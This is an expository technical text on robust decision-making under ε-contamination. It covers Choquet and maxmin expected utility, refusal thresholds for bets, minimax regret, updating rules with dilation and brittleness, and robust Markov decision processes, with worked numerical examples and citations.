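Choquet expected utility represents belief by a single capacity v, a measure that need not be additive, and values an act by the Choquet integral of its utility. David Schmeidler set out this rule in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). The weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the act's outcomes, as Mark Machina explains in his contribution to the obituary Khan (2022), *David Schmeidler (1939–2022)*. The corresponding independence axiom applies only to acts that never rank two states in opposite orders. Such acts cannot hedge one another,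 because each does better where the others do.

### When the two rules agree

Suppose the agent's capacity v is two-monotone, or convex, meaning that it satisfies the two-alternating inequality in reverse. Schmeidler proved that the Choquet integral then equals the lowest expectation over the core of v, the set of all distributions that give every event at least the value v gives it. The two rules therefore agree when the credal set is the entire core of v.

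Contamination neighborhoods meet both conditions. Their lower probability, which equals (1 − ε)P(A) for every event A except the whole space, is two-monotone, and its core is the neighborhood.

Either condition can fail. The first fails for the two fair coins with an unknown link, whose lower probability is not convex. A payoff of 1 for each head has a maxmin value of 1 but a Choquet value of ½. No other capacity would reproduce the maxmin agent's choices, because bets on single events already determine v.

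The second failure occurs when the set leaves out part of the core. One example is the set of all distributions of a reading between 0 and 1 that have a mean of at most 0.1. If the agent receives 1 minus the reading, the maxmin value is 0.9, but the Choquet value is 0.67 because the core also contains distributions with a mean of 0.33.

There are also Choquet agents whom no credal set describes. Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009), in *Neo-additive capacities and updating*, study capacities that lead to the value

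b·E_P[u] + a·(best utility) + (1 − a − b)·(worst utility).

When a = 0 and b = 1 − ε, this is ε-contamination. When a > 0 and there are at least three possible states, the capacity is not convex, and the agent's optimism about the best outcome violates uncertainty aversion.

### What came from Huber and Strassen

Gilboa and Schmeidler wrote of their approach that "these ideas are not new". They credited Cedric Smith with proposing intervals of priors in 1961. They cited Huber and Strassen for using the Choquet integral to test between two sets of distributions, and for examples of sets whose lower probability is not convex. Their proof constructs the credal set with a separating hyperplane, a standard tool of convex analysis, and does not use least favorable pairs.

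Schmeidler seems to have invented both the urn problem and the Choquet integral independently, according to Wakker (2020) in *A Personal Tribute to David Schmeidler's Influence*. Others told him about Ellsberg only later, and the mathematician Claude Dellacherie told him at a conference that Gustave Choquet had published the integral decades before. This is a colleague's recollection, but it fits Schmeidler's background in cooperative game theory, where nonadditive set functions and their cores were familiar.

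The contamination set is older than Huber's 1964 paper. Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, traces the structure to a 1952 paper on Bayesian analysis by Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, and the matching decision rule to Ellsberg in 1961. Ellsberg suggested weighting the best estimate of the probabilities by the agent's confidence in it and giving the remaining weight to the least favorable distribution. Later work borrowed from Huber directly. Eichberger and colleagues mention a 2009 paper by Chateauneuf, Faro, Gajdos and Jaffray that uses the perspective of robust statistics to study how such beliefs are updated.

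Much of the resemblance between Huber's program and maxmin expected utility comes from Wald's earlier minimax criterion, which both contain. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their set C can also represent the possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case their axioms imply Wald's rule.

### Why Walley does not require two-monotone beliefs

Huber and Strassen relied on the two-alternating property to guarantee a least favorable pair. Walley saw computational convenience as the only argument for the property. He instead requires a rational agent to be coherent, meaning that the agent's prices must not expose the agent to a sure loss and must be consistent with one another.

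An agent who pays no more for a payoff than its smallest expectation over a nonempty credal set avoids a sure loss. The proof requires no assumptions about capacities. For any member Q of the set, the agent never pays more for a payoff than its expectation under Q. Every purchase, and every combination of purchases, therefore has a nonnegative expected gain under Q, so it can't lose in every outcome.

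The linked coins pass this test although their lower probability is not two-monotone. An agent who insisted on two-monotonicity would have to give up something known about the coins. Montes, Miranda and Vicig (2018), in *2-monotone outer approximations of coherent lower probabilities*, use linear programming to find a two-monotone lower probability as close as possible to a given coherent one without adding information. Adding no information about the coins means that the lower probability of at least one head stays at or below ½ and that of two heads stays at 0. The two-monotone inequality then limits the sum of the lower probabilities of heads on the first coin and heads on the second to at most ½. At least one coin would therefore get a lower probability of heads of ¼ or less, even though the agent knows that both are fair.

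Where convex capacities fit, easier computation is still a reason to prefer them. An agent can compute the Choquet integral by sorting the outcomes once, whereas with a general credal set it must solve an optimization problem for each action.

### A fixed weight on the worst outcome

The maxmin rule for a contamination neighborhood follows from the formula for the largest expected loss, with utility in place of loss. If u is the utility of an action in each state, the worst contamination puts all its mass on the state where u is lowest. The agent should therefore choose the action that maximizes

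(1 − ε)·E_P[u] + ε·(worst utility).

The worst H can be different for each action, so in general no single distribution in the neighborhood accounts for the agent's choices.

Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, found conditions on preferences that hold exactly when an agent follows this formula. They keep the five axioms that Schmeidler used for Choquet expected utility and add two that refer to a given ε:

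- No act is better than a lottery that gives the act's best outcome with probability 1 − ε and its worst outcome with probability ε.
- Given the other axioms, every act f is then as good as a lottery that gives some constant act y with probability 1 − ε and the worst outcome of f with probability ε. These constant acts must combine linearly when acts are mixed, and an act that is at least as good in every state must have a y at least as good, whatever the worst outcomes are.

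For the bet at ε = 0.05, with utility equal to money, the first axiom caps the bet's value at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the actual value is 3.46. Removing the 5% weight on the loss of 100 leaves a constant act worth 8.9, the expected payoff under P. In general, apart from the fixed weight on the worst outcome, the agent maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way. When ε = 0, the axioms reduce to those of Anscombe and Aumann's classical theory.

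Nishimura and Ozaki put ε into the axioms, whereas Kopylov derives it from choices. He considers two rankings. One covers choices that the agent must make now. The other, which he calls firm preference, covers cases where the agent would choose f over g now even with the option of waiting for more information. Firm preference reveals a set Δ of beliefs that the agent might hold later, because the agent commits to f only if it has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in Δ. When the choice cannot wait, the agent maximizes

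(1 − ε)·E_p[u] + ε·(lowest expected utility over Δ),

where p is a member of Δ.

Kopylov's main axiom, Cautious Independence, requires that a preference for f over g still hold after both are mixed with a third act h, if h hedges f at least as well as it hedges g. The two rankings determine Δ, p and ε uniquely unless all the weight is on the least favorable member of Δ.

Huber's neighborhood is the case where Δ contains every distribution. Such an agent would postpone choosing whenever neither act is at least as good as the other in every state. If it could wait, it would therefore neither accept nor refuse the bet above, however small ε is.

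Whether the model explains Ellsberg's observations depends on Δ. Kopylov uses another of Ellsberg's urns, with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "green or blue" to a bet on "red or green". The table gives the values of these bets for a prize of 100, with p = 1/3 for each color and ε = 0.3.

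| Bet | Δ respects the 30 red balls | Δ contains every distribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| Blue | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Green or blue | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Red or green | 56.7 | 46.7 |

The second column reproduces Ellsberg's pattern and the third does not. Changing p or ε would not fix the third column, because with unrestricted contamination a bet on any uncertain event A is worth 100(1 − ε)P(A). The agent therefore ranks such bets exactly as P does, and no probability distribution yields Ellsberg's pattern. Huber's neighborhood discounts every uncertain event by the same factor, whereas Ellsberg's subjects trust the number of red balls and doubt only the numbers of the other colors.

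Kopylov also points out that in statistics ε is the amount of error thought possible in the prior, while in his model it measures how strongly imprecise knowledge affects behavior. He reports that a 1964 experiment by Becker and Brownson, in which the experimenters stated the possible range of probabilities, gave an estimated average weight of 0.768 on the least favorable distribution, and that other experiments gave mixed results. The 0.768 figure does not indicate a contamination rate, because the weight falls on the worst member of a limited set.

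### When the agent refuses the bet

The thresholds that follow are direct consequences of the formula, with utility equal to money. Accepting the bet has the value

(1 − ε) × 8.9 − ε × 100 = 8.9 − 108.9ε,

and refusing it is worth 0. The agent refuses once ε exceeds 8.9/108.9, or about 8.2%. At that point the worst distribution in the set gives the loss a probability of 9.1%, which is where the bet breaks even.

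If a loss of 10,000 is also possible but has nominal probability zero, the expected payoff under P is still 8.9, but the threshold falls to 8.9/10,008.9, or about 0.09%. In general, the threshold is m/(m + L), where m is the nominal expected gain and L is the worst possible loss. The nominal probabilities affect it only through m, so for a given m, a worst loss with probability zero under P lowers the threshold as much as an equally large one that is merely unlikely.

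At ε = 1%, the low end of Huber's usual range of gross-error rates, the agent refuses every bet whose worst loss is more than 99 times its nominal gain. The agent would refuse many ordinary activities, such as driving to a shop to save a few dollars, if staying at home were perfectly safe.

The kind of neighborhood again makes a large difference. The table shows the ε above which the agent refuses.

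| Neighborhood | Largest loss 100 | Loss of 10,000 possible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contamination | 8.2% | 0.09% |
| Total variation | 8.1% | 0.09% |
| Subtractive | 809% | 809% |

The subtractive neighborhood can raise an outcome's probability by a factor of at most 1 + ε, so the loss of 10,000 remains impossible. The agent refuses only if the ordinary loss could be about nine times as likely as it is under P. This set protects the agent well against selective omission from past records, but not at all against an unforeseen kind of loss.

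The choice thus depends on which outcomes the agent regards as possible. Nishimura and Ozaki's rule takes the worst outcome over all states in the model. Eichberger and colleagues let the agent treat some events as null and leave them out when finding the worst outcome. The agent must then decide whether the loss of 10,000 is negligible or only has probability zero under P, and P does not determine which.

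Contamination does not make the agent more cautious when all actions have the same worst outcome w. Each action then has the value (1 − ε)E_P[u] + εw. Since εw is the same for all of them, the agent ranks them by E_P[u] for any ε below 1, as it would without contamination.

Suppose that a fire with nominal probability zero would cost the agent 10,000 whether or not the agent takes the original bet. If a fire would also cancel the bet, both actions have the worst outcome −10,000, and the agent accepts at every ε below 1. If the bet would go ahead despite the fire, the worst outcome of accepting is −10,100. The value of accepting minus the value of refusing is then 8.9 − 108.9ε, so the refusal threshold is again 8.2%. The fire risk lowers the threshold to 0.09% only when the agent takes it on by accepting the bet.

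### How acting differs from estimating

A statistician using a robust estimator and a maxmin agent guard against the same set of distributions, but they care about different quantities. The statistician wants to estimate a feature of the uncontaminated part, such as the center of the good readings, while the agent's expected utility depends on the actual distribution, including the contamination.

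Suppose a record of 1,000 earlier plays contains 800 gains of 10 and 200 losses of 100. The median payoff is 10, which would be the right answer if the losses were clerical errors and every play had really paid 10. If the losses were real, the average payoff is −12, and an agent who relied on the median would accept a bad bet. The agent therefore has to ask whether the contamination affects only the record or also future payoffs. Blanchet and colleagues draw this distinction between robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization.

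Another difference is that a statistician can protect against an extreme reading by choosing ψ to limit its influence, whereas an agent who loses 10,000 cannot reduce the loss by replacing it with 100 in the calculation.

An agent can sometimes limit its losses by taking a different action. At ε = 1%, the bet with a possible loss of 10,000 has a value of 0.99 × 8.9 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −91.2. Insurance that limits the loss to 100 raises the value to 7.8, so the agent would pay a premium of up to 7.8 per play. Under P alone the insurance is worth nothing, because P gives the insured event probability zero.

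If the possible losses have no limit and utility falls without bound, the formula gives an action a value of minus infinity for every ε above zero, so the agent cannot use it to rank two such actions. Nishimura and Ozaki avoid this problem by considering only acts with finitely many outcomes. The sample mean has infinite worst-case variance for a similar reason, but a statistician can switch to another estimator, while the agent can choose only among the available actions.

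### Minimax regret on the same bet

Maxmin expected utility ignores what the agent gives up by refusing a bet. Leonard Savage proposed counting this as well, by minimizing the largest regret. Gilboa and Schmeidler explicitly distinguish his criterion from Wald's, which is the one their axioms lead to.

In one version, regret is the shortfall from the best action for the true distribution Q. Over the contamination neighborhood, the bet's expected payoff ranges from 8.9 − 108.9ε to 8.9 + 1.1ε. The maximum regret is therefore 8.9 + 1.1ε for refusing and 108.9ε − 8.9 for accepting, or zero if that is negative. Accepting has the smaller maximum regret until ε reaches 17.8/107.8, or about 16.5%.

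Another version measures regret after the outcome is known, so accepting the bet gives a regret of 100 if it loses, and refusing it gives a regret of 10 if it would have won. The agent minimizes the largest expected regret over the neighborhood. This gives the following thresholds for refusing.

| Criterion | Largest loss 100 | Loss of 10,000 possible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maxmin expected utility | 8.2% | 0.09% |
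| Regret relative to the best action for Q | 16.5% | 0.18% |
| Regret relative to the best action for the outcome | 9.0% | 0.09% |

Under the regret criterion, the agent here tolerates at most about twice as much contamination, and the possible loss of 10,000 still lowers the threshold about a hundredfold. The choice remains sensitive to extreme losses because a large loss is also a large regret.

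If the agent may randomize, minimizing the largest regret of the first kind no longer produces an abrupt switch from accepting to refusing. Above ε = 8.2%, the agent accepts with probability (8.9 + 1.1ε)/(110ε), which is 82% at ε = 10% and 50% at ε = 16.5%. A maxmin agent at ε = 10% gains nothing from randomizing and refuses.

Minimax regret has a drawback that maxmin avoids, which is that the comparison between two actions can depend on a third. At ε = 10%, without randomization, the largest regret is 1.99 for accepting the bet and 9.01 for refusing it, so the agent accepts. The choice changes if the agent is also offered the other side of the bet at four times the stake, which loses 40 when the original bet wins and pays 400 when it loses. Under the worst distribution for the original bet, this second bet has an expected payoff of 7.96, which raises the largest regret of accepting the original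 to 9.95. The largest regret of refusing both bets is still 9.01, and that of taking the second is about 45, so the agent now refuses both.

Many decision theorists would count this reversal against minimax regret. The economist Nehring, however, argues that robust choice is inherently context-dependent and may legitimately violate standard consistency conditions. In Nehring's view, ambiguity aversion is a "semi-rational response" that emerges only if one forces consistency on the agent. A maxmin agent is consistent in this sense because the value of each action depends only on that action and the credal set. At ε = 10%, it refuses the bet with or without the third option.

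## Updating a contaminated set on evidence

Huber's statistician commits to an estimator or a test before seeing any data. The neighborhood is used only to choose that procedure, so Huber needed no rule for updating the neighborhood. An agent that acts between observations needs such a rule, because before each choice it must work out which probabilities the evidence so far supports.

The usual way to update a contaminated set is the generalized Bayes rule, which conditions every member of the set on the evidence. The lower probability of A given an observation B is the smallest value of P(A∩B)/P(B) over the set, and the upper probability is the largest. These ratios are defined if every member gives B a positive probability. In a contamination neighborhood with ε below 1, every member does so whenever the nominal model does, because contamination removes at most a fraction ε of any event's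 probability.

### Contaminating the prior

Suppose that the agent contaminates only its prior π. James Berger and Mark Berliner studied the resulting set of mixtures, (1 − ε)π + εH, in 1986. Let L(θ) be the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the parameter is θ. Let m be the average of L under π, and let p be the ordinary posterior probability of A. Under a contaminated prior, the posterior probability of A is

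[(1 − ε)mp + εx] / [(1 − ε)m + εx + εy],

where x and y are the contributions to the average of L under H from parameter values inside and outside A. The ratio rises with x and falls with y. It is therefore largest when H puts all its mass on the value in A with the highest likelihood, and smallest when H puts it all on the value outside A with the highest likelihood. This gives

- upper posterior = [(1 − ε)mp + ε·sup_A L] / [(1 − ε)m + ε·sup_A L];
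- lower posterior = (1 − ε)mp / [(1 − ε)m + ε·sup_Aᶜ L].

For example, let A have prior probability ½ with ε = 0.1, so its prior interval is 0.45 to 0.55. A test comes back positive with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. After a positive result, m = 0.5 and p = 0.9. The upper posterior is 0.495/0.54 = 0.917, and the lower is 0.405/0.46 = 0.880.

With only two hypotheses, a positive result multiplies the odds of A by 9 under every prior in the set, so the highest odds stay 1.49 times the lowest. A subsequent negative result would return the probability of A to the interval of 0.45 to 0.55.

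With a continuous parameter, more data can widen the bounds. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, mention such a result by Pericchi and Walley for normal readings. The table is calculated from the formulas above, using a standard normal prior with ε = 0.1 and readings with standard deviation 1. The event A is that the true mean lies in the usual 95% interval around the sample mean.

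| Readings | Sample mean | Ordinary posterior of A | Lower and upper posterior |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0 | 0.951 | 0.817 to 0.977 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.362 to 0.996 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.941 | 0.062 to 0.999 |

The nominal prior spreads its mass over many values, most of which fit the data badly, while H can put all its mass just outside the interval, where the likelihood is still 15% of its maximum. H's advantage over the nominal prior grows as the sample gets larger or the sample mean moves away from its expected value under that prior. The problem arises because the interval shrinks as data arrive. For a fixed interval around the true mean, both bounds converge to 1.

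### When the bounds are exact

Wasserman and Kadane (1990), in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, gave a bound for general sets of priors. Write U for the Choquet integral with respect to the upper prior probability and D for the one with respect to the lower. With 1_A equal to 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, the upper posterior of A is at most

U(L·1_A) / [U(L·1_A) + D(L·1_Aᶜ)].

For contamination, the first integral is (1 − ε)mp + ε·sup_A L and the second is (1 − ε)m(1 − p), which gives the formula above. Wasserman and Kadane proved that if the set is weakly compact and closed under majorization, the bound is sharp if and only if the upper prior probability is two-alternating. Closed under majorization means, roughly, that if the set contains a density, it also contains every less concentrated one.

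The bound combines the largest possible contribution from A with the smallest possible contribution from its complement. These could come from different priors, but because the upper probability is two-alternating, a single prior attains both. To construct it, we list the parameter values in A from highest likelihood to lowest, then those outside A from lowest to highest. The construction used earlier for the Choquet integral then yields a prior that gives every initial segment of this list its upper probability.

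Without the property, the formula can give an upper bound that is too high, as the two fair coins with an unknown link show. Suppose a light comes on for certain if the coins match, and half the time if they differ. The light is no evidence about the first coin, so heads still has probability ½ under every member of the set. The formula gives an upper bound of ⅔, because it uses coins that always match in one integral and coins that always differ in the other.

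Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*, also allow for doubt about the likelihood. Their upper bound on the posterior probability of A uses the highest likelihood in the set for parameter values in A and the lowest for values outside A. They state that the bound is exact when the upper prior is two-alternating, but attaining it also requires a member of the likelihood set that combines those two extremes. They prove that the upper posterior is again two-alternating, so the agent can apply the formula repeatedly.

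In the test example, with 5% contamination of the results, the probability of a positive result can range from 0.855 to 0.905 if A is true and from 0.095 to 0.145 if A is false. One positive result then gives A a posterior probability of 0.828 to 0.921, instead of 0.880 to 0.917 with an exact likelihood. Doubt about the likelihood also accumulates over repeated results. If the contamination may change from one result to the next, the probability of A after ten positive and ten negative results can be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.993. With an exact likelihood, it would be 0.45 to 0.55.

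### Dilation

Contaminating the joint distribution of two events has a stranger effect. Let A and B be independent under P, each with probability ½, and let ε = 0.1. The interval for A is 0.45 to 0.55. If the agent observes B, the bounds become

- lower: 0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.409;
- upper: (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.591.

By symmetry, observing that B did not occur gives the same interval. The interval for A therefore becomes wider whichever outcome the agent observes, which is called dilation.

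Observing B rules out half the nominal probability, but all the contamination may lie inside B. Its share can therefore rise from 10% to 0.1/0.55, or 18%. In general, the interval after observing B has width

ε / [(1 − ε)P(B) + ε],

which is close to 1 when B is rare. If the agent contaminates the joint distribution of eleven fair coin tosses by 10% and then sees ten of them, the probability of heads on the eleventh ranges from 0.004 to 0.996. Huber's independent readings do not allow this, because there the contamination cannot link one reading to the next.

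A wider interval counts as dilation only if it contains the old one after both outcomes. Wasserman and Seidenfeld give the exact condition for contamination neighborhoods. Let d = P(A∩B) − P(A)P(B), which is zero under independence. Dilation occurs exactly when ε is larger than all four of these numbers:

d/[P(A)P(Bᶜ)], d/[P(Aᶜ)P(B)], −d/[P(A)P(B)], −d/[P(Aᶜ)P(Bᶜ)].

If A and B each have probability ½, the largest of the four is the absolute value of their correlation. For example, if B raises the nominal probability of A to 0.6, the correlation is 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the interval for A is 0.49 to 0.67 after observing B and 0.33 to 0.51 after observing its complement. Both are wider than the original interval of 0.45 to 0.55, but neither contains it, so the agent still learns something about the direction in which the probability of A has moved.

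Total-variation neighborhoods dilate too. With ε = 0.1 and the same independent events, the interval for A widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.3–0.7. Wasserman and Seidenfeld found that among a broad class of neighborhoods of the uniform distribution on an interval, only density ratio neighborhoods never dilate. These contain every density whose largest value is at most k times its smallest. Conditioning preserves this limit, so the odds of A range over a factor of k² both before and after the observation, and the new interval therefore cannot strictly contain the old one. However, an agent who uses these neighborhoods to avoid dilation gives up protection against gross errors. With k = 1.22, the interval for a fair event is 0.45–0.55, but an event of nominal probability 0.001 can have a probability of at most about 0.0012.

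### Is dilation a defect?

The Ellsberg example in the previous section contains a case of dilation. Before the coin toss that picks a color, the bet wins with probability exactly 50%. After the toss, that probability is between 30% and 70%, whichever side came up, and the bet's value to a maxmin agent falls from $50 to $30. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that if any event has an imprecise probability, adding independent coins with suitable biases always produces an event that dilates.

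This conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good's result that an agent with an exact probability never expects to decide worse after looking at free information. The agent with the urn might pay to avoid seeing the coin. Weichselberger and Pöhlmann encountered dilation in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information that causes it. Wasserman finds such consequences unacceptable.

In a published discussion of the paper, Constantinos Goutis replied that dilation introduces no new uncertainty. He argued that the agent already knew little about how A and B were related, but the probability of A alone did not show this. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed and called dilation a diagnostic for indeterminacy hidden in the joint distribution. In the example with ε = 0.1, B is evidence for A under some distributions in the set and evidence against A under others, so an agent who expected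 B to be irrelevant was assuming an independence that does not hold throughout the set.

How serious dilation is depends on what the interval represents. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, consider it troubling if the interval estimates a true probability, because inference usually aims to narrow the interval. If the endpoints are buying and selling prices, a wider interval only means that the agent declines more bets. Wheeler, in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, adds that whether the agent should refuse free information depends on the decision rule, and that some rules for sets of probabilities never recommend refusing. This answers the objection to the updating rule but does not help an agent committed to maxmin choice.

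### Rules that discard part of the set

Other updating rules condition only some members of the set. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, show that for two-monotone lower probabilities the main rules differ only in which members they keep:

- The generalized Bayes rule keeps all of them.
- Dempster's rule keeps those that gave the observation B its highest probability.
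- The geometric rule keeps those that gave B its lowest probability.

In the dilation example, Dempster's rule keeps the members whose contamination lies entirely inside B. These include the two that produce the extremes, so the rule gives the same interval as the generalized Bayes rule, 0.409 to 0.591. The geometric rule keeps the members whose contamination lies entirely outside B and gives exactly ½, whether B or its complement is observed. Gong and Meng call this contraction and consider it no better than dilation, because if every possible observation would rule out the same values, the agent could have ruled them out without looking. They prove that for two-monotone lower probabilities, whenever Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates an event on an observation with two possible outcomes, the other rule contracts it.

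Both rules can also lead to a sure loss. In the three prisoners problem, one of the prisoners A, B and C will go free, each with probability ⅓. The guard tells A the name of another prisoner who will die. If A is to go free, the guard can name either B or C, and A does not know which the guard would choose. After A hears "B", the probability that A goes free is δ/(1 + δ), where δ is the guard's probability of naming B if A is to go free. The generalized Bayes rule gives the range 0 to ½, Dempster's rule gives ½, and the geometric rule gives 0. Each rule gives the same result if the guard says "C".

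Before the guard speaks, a prisoner who uses Dempster's rule would pay up to 67 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A dies. Afterward, whichever name the guard gives, the prisoner would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A goes free. The two tickets together cost up to $1.17 and always pay $1. Dempster's rule in effect sets δ to 1 after "B" and to 0 after "C", although any one guard has a single value of δ.

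The generalized Bayes rule cannot produce a sure loss or a contraction. Under any member of the set, the probability of A is an average of its conditional probabilities, so at least one of them is no higher than that probability. Because this holds for the member with the lowest probability for A, some observation must leave the lower bound unchanged or reduce it. Wheeler therefore keeps the generalized Bayes rule and accepts dilation. However, the rule can prevent learning. If the bounds for A start at 0 and 1, they stay there after every observation, however informative. Contaminated priors avoid this for ε below 1, because the two bounds for any hypothesis then start at most ε apart.

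Augustin and Schollmeyer relate the rules to two tasks, focusing and revision. In focusing, the agent applies its general knowledge unchanged to the case at hand, which calls for the generalized Bayes rule. In revision, the agent uses the observation to correct that knowledge. Dempster's rule is a strong form of revision that keeps only the prior that best predicted the observation. In the example with the contaminated prior, a positive result leaves the prior with probability 0.55 for A, which gives a posterior of 0.917. A negative result would have left the prior with probability 0.45. The rule thus uses the result twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it, which Augustin and Schollmeyer describe as overfitting.

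A rule introduced by Cattaneo is a compromise between the generalized Bayes rule and Dempster's rule. It keeps every member of the set that gives the observation at least α times the highest probability any member gives it. The rule reduces to the generalized Bayes rule at α = 0 and to Dempster's rule at α = 1. At α = 0.95, the positive result gives a posterior of 0.906 to 0.917. For α above 0, the rule can learn even when the initial bounds are 0 and 1, but it is not coherent in Walley's sense. *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (2021) characterizes another family that includes both rules. *Settle the Unsettling* (Liu and Martin, 2021) instead proposes inferential models, a framework that avoids sure loss.

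### Brittleness

When the agent doubts the distribution of the readings, recording them more precisely can make the generalized Bayes rule useless. Suppose the two normal distributions from the earlier example, with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1, each have a prior probability of exactly ½ and 5% contamination, and an instrument shows 0. The posterior probability of mean 1 reaches its upper bound when all the contamination under that hypothesis falls on the displayed value and none of the contamination under the other hypothesis does. It reaches its lower bound in the reverse case.

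| How the instrument records the reading | Posterior for mean 1 without contamination | Lower and upper posterior |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only as above or below ½ | 0.309 | 0.293 to 0.343 |
| To one decimal place | 0.378 | 0.207 to 0.658 |
| To two decimal places | 0.378 | 0.041 to 0.932 |
| To three decimal places | 0.378 | 0.005 to 0.993 |

Each extra decimal place makes the displayed value rarer under both hypotheses, but contamination can still put 5% probability on that value. In Huber's test, a reading of 0 multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 0.61, however many decimals the instrument shows. The posterior bounds let the contamination depend on the reading, whereas Huber's test requires it to be chosen beforehand. In the test, contamination at 0 does less harm than contamination further out, where each reading multiplies the ratio by the lower limit of 0.39.

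Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, proved much more general results of this kind. In one, the agent wants to estimate the mean of a quantity X whose distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is unknown. It specifies its prior only through the joint distribution of the first k moments, the averages of X, X² and so on up to Xᵏ. If that joint distribution has a density, then as the readings become more precise, the posterior estimates of the mean from the priors that fit this specification spread to cover the whole range from 0 to 1. This happens for every k and any number of readings.

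Another result starts from a fully specified Bayesian model and lets each distribution in it move by less than α in the Prokhorov metric. Two distributions are within α in this metric if the probability that one gives to any event is at most α more than the probability that the other gives to outcomes within α of that event. If no distribution in the model gives probability α or more to any interval as narrow as the precision of the readings, the posterior estimate can reach the highest or lowest value that the original prior treats as possible, however many readings there are. The result also holds for total variation if the parameter space is compact, the model is continuous and the quantity of interest is the probability of a fixed event.

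The proof slightly changes the model so that the observed data become almost impossible under all but a few distributions. In one example, the agent observes a single reading of 0.5. The change cuts the density near 0.5 by a factor of about a billion, except under distributions with a mean near 1. It is small in total variation because it affects only a very narrow interval, but it moves the posterior estimate of the mean from ½ to almost 1.

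Brittleness therefore requires neighborhoods that allow large relative changes in the probability of the exact data. It does not arise when the readings take finitely many values and the perturbations are small enough. Contaminating only the prior does not produce it either, because that leaves the likelihood of the data fixed.

Owhadi and colleagues also show that limiting these relative changes restricts learning. In their example, the quantity of interest is the probability of a reading of at least ¾, and its largest prior value is ½. They require every candidate distribution to give the observed data a probability within a factor c of a reference value. The largest posterior value is then c²/(1 + c²) at fine precision. At c = 1 it stays at ½, because the data are equally probable under every candidate and the agent learns nothing from them. It is 0.8 at c = 2 and 0.99 at c = 10. If the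 limit applies to each reading separately, the factors multiply, so with 20 readings and a tolerance of 10% each, the largest posterior value is 0.98.

An obvious objection is that the worst priors look absurd and depend on the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst priors depend on the data in any sensitivity analysis of this kind, and that these priors show directions in which the posterior is unstable. This explains the mathematics but gives an agent no reason to take such priors seriously. In the comments under *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, a guest post on a statistics blog, Christian Hennig asked Owhadi and Scovel whether requiring smooth or unimodal densities would remove the sudden drops around the data. They responded by discussing another kind of robustness and left his question open.

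That other kind measures how small changes affect the distribution of posteriors over possible samples, so the data are not fixed in advance. Owhadi and Scovel find instability there too, but from a different cause. Moving a tiny amount of prior mass away from the true distribution can prevent the posterior from ever converging to it. Hennig objected that a Bayesian can avoid priors that exclude a serious candidate. Owhadi and Scovel accepted this for a compact parameter space and a correct model, but maintained that even a smooth prior can be unstable when the model is misspecified.

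David Rohde suggested dividing the range of the readings into a few intervals. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that a coarse enough division restores robustness but weakens convergence to the truth. The table shows the same tradeoff. Knowing only that the reading was below ½ keeps the posterior between 0.293 and 0.343, while knowing it to three decimal places rules out almost no value of the posterior.

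## Acting repeatedly under a contaminated model

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A policy specifies the action for each state. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) notes that 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the process stops at each step and yields no further reward. The process then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is called the effective horizon.

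Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)].

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) let nature pick the transition probabilities from a set each time the agent acts. They showed that the same recursion holds if the lowest expectation over the set replaces the ordinary one. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, took the set from Huber's 1965 paper on testing. With probability 1 − ε the next state follows P, and with probability ε it follows any distribution at all. By the formula for a single choice, the lowest expectation is (1 − ε) times the nominal one plus ε times the worst value, so

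V(s) = max over a of {r(s,a) + γ[(1 − ε) Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) + ε·min V]},

where min V is the lowest value of any state.

### Why contamination shortens the horizon

The term γε·min V is the same for every state and every action, so it never changes which action is best. To remove it, let

c = γε·min V / [1 − γ(1 − ε)] and W(s) = V(s) − c.

Substituting W + c for V in the equation cancels the constant and leaves

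W(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ P(s′|s,a)W(s′)].

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor γ(1 − ε). An agent that guards against contamination therefore behaves exactly like one that assumes the nominal model is correct and discounts the future more heavily. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022) prove this equivalence in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* and take it as a sign of how limited the contamination set is.

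| ε | Discount factor γ(1 − ε), for γ = 0.99 | Effective horizon |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.990 | 100 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 50 steps |
| 0.05 | 0.941 | 17 steps |
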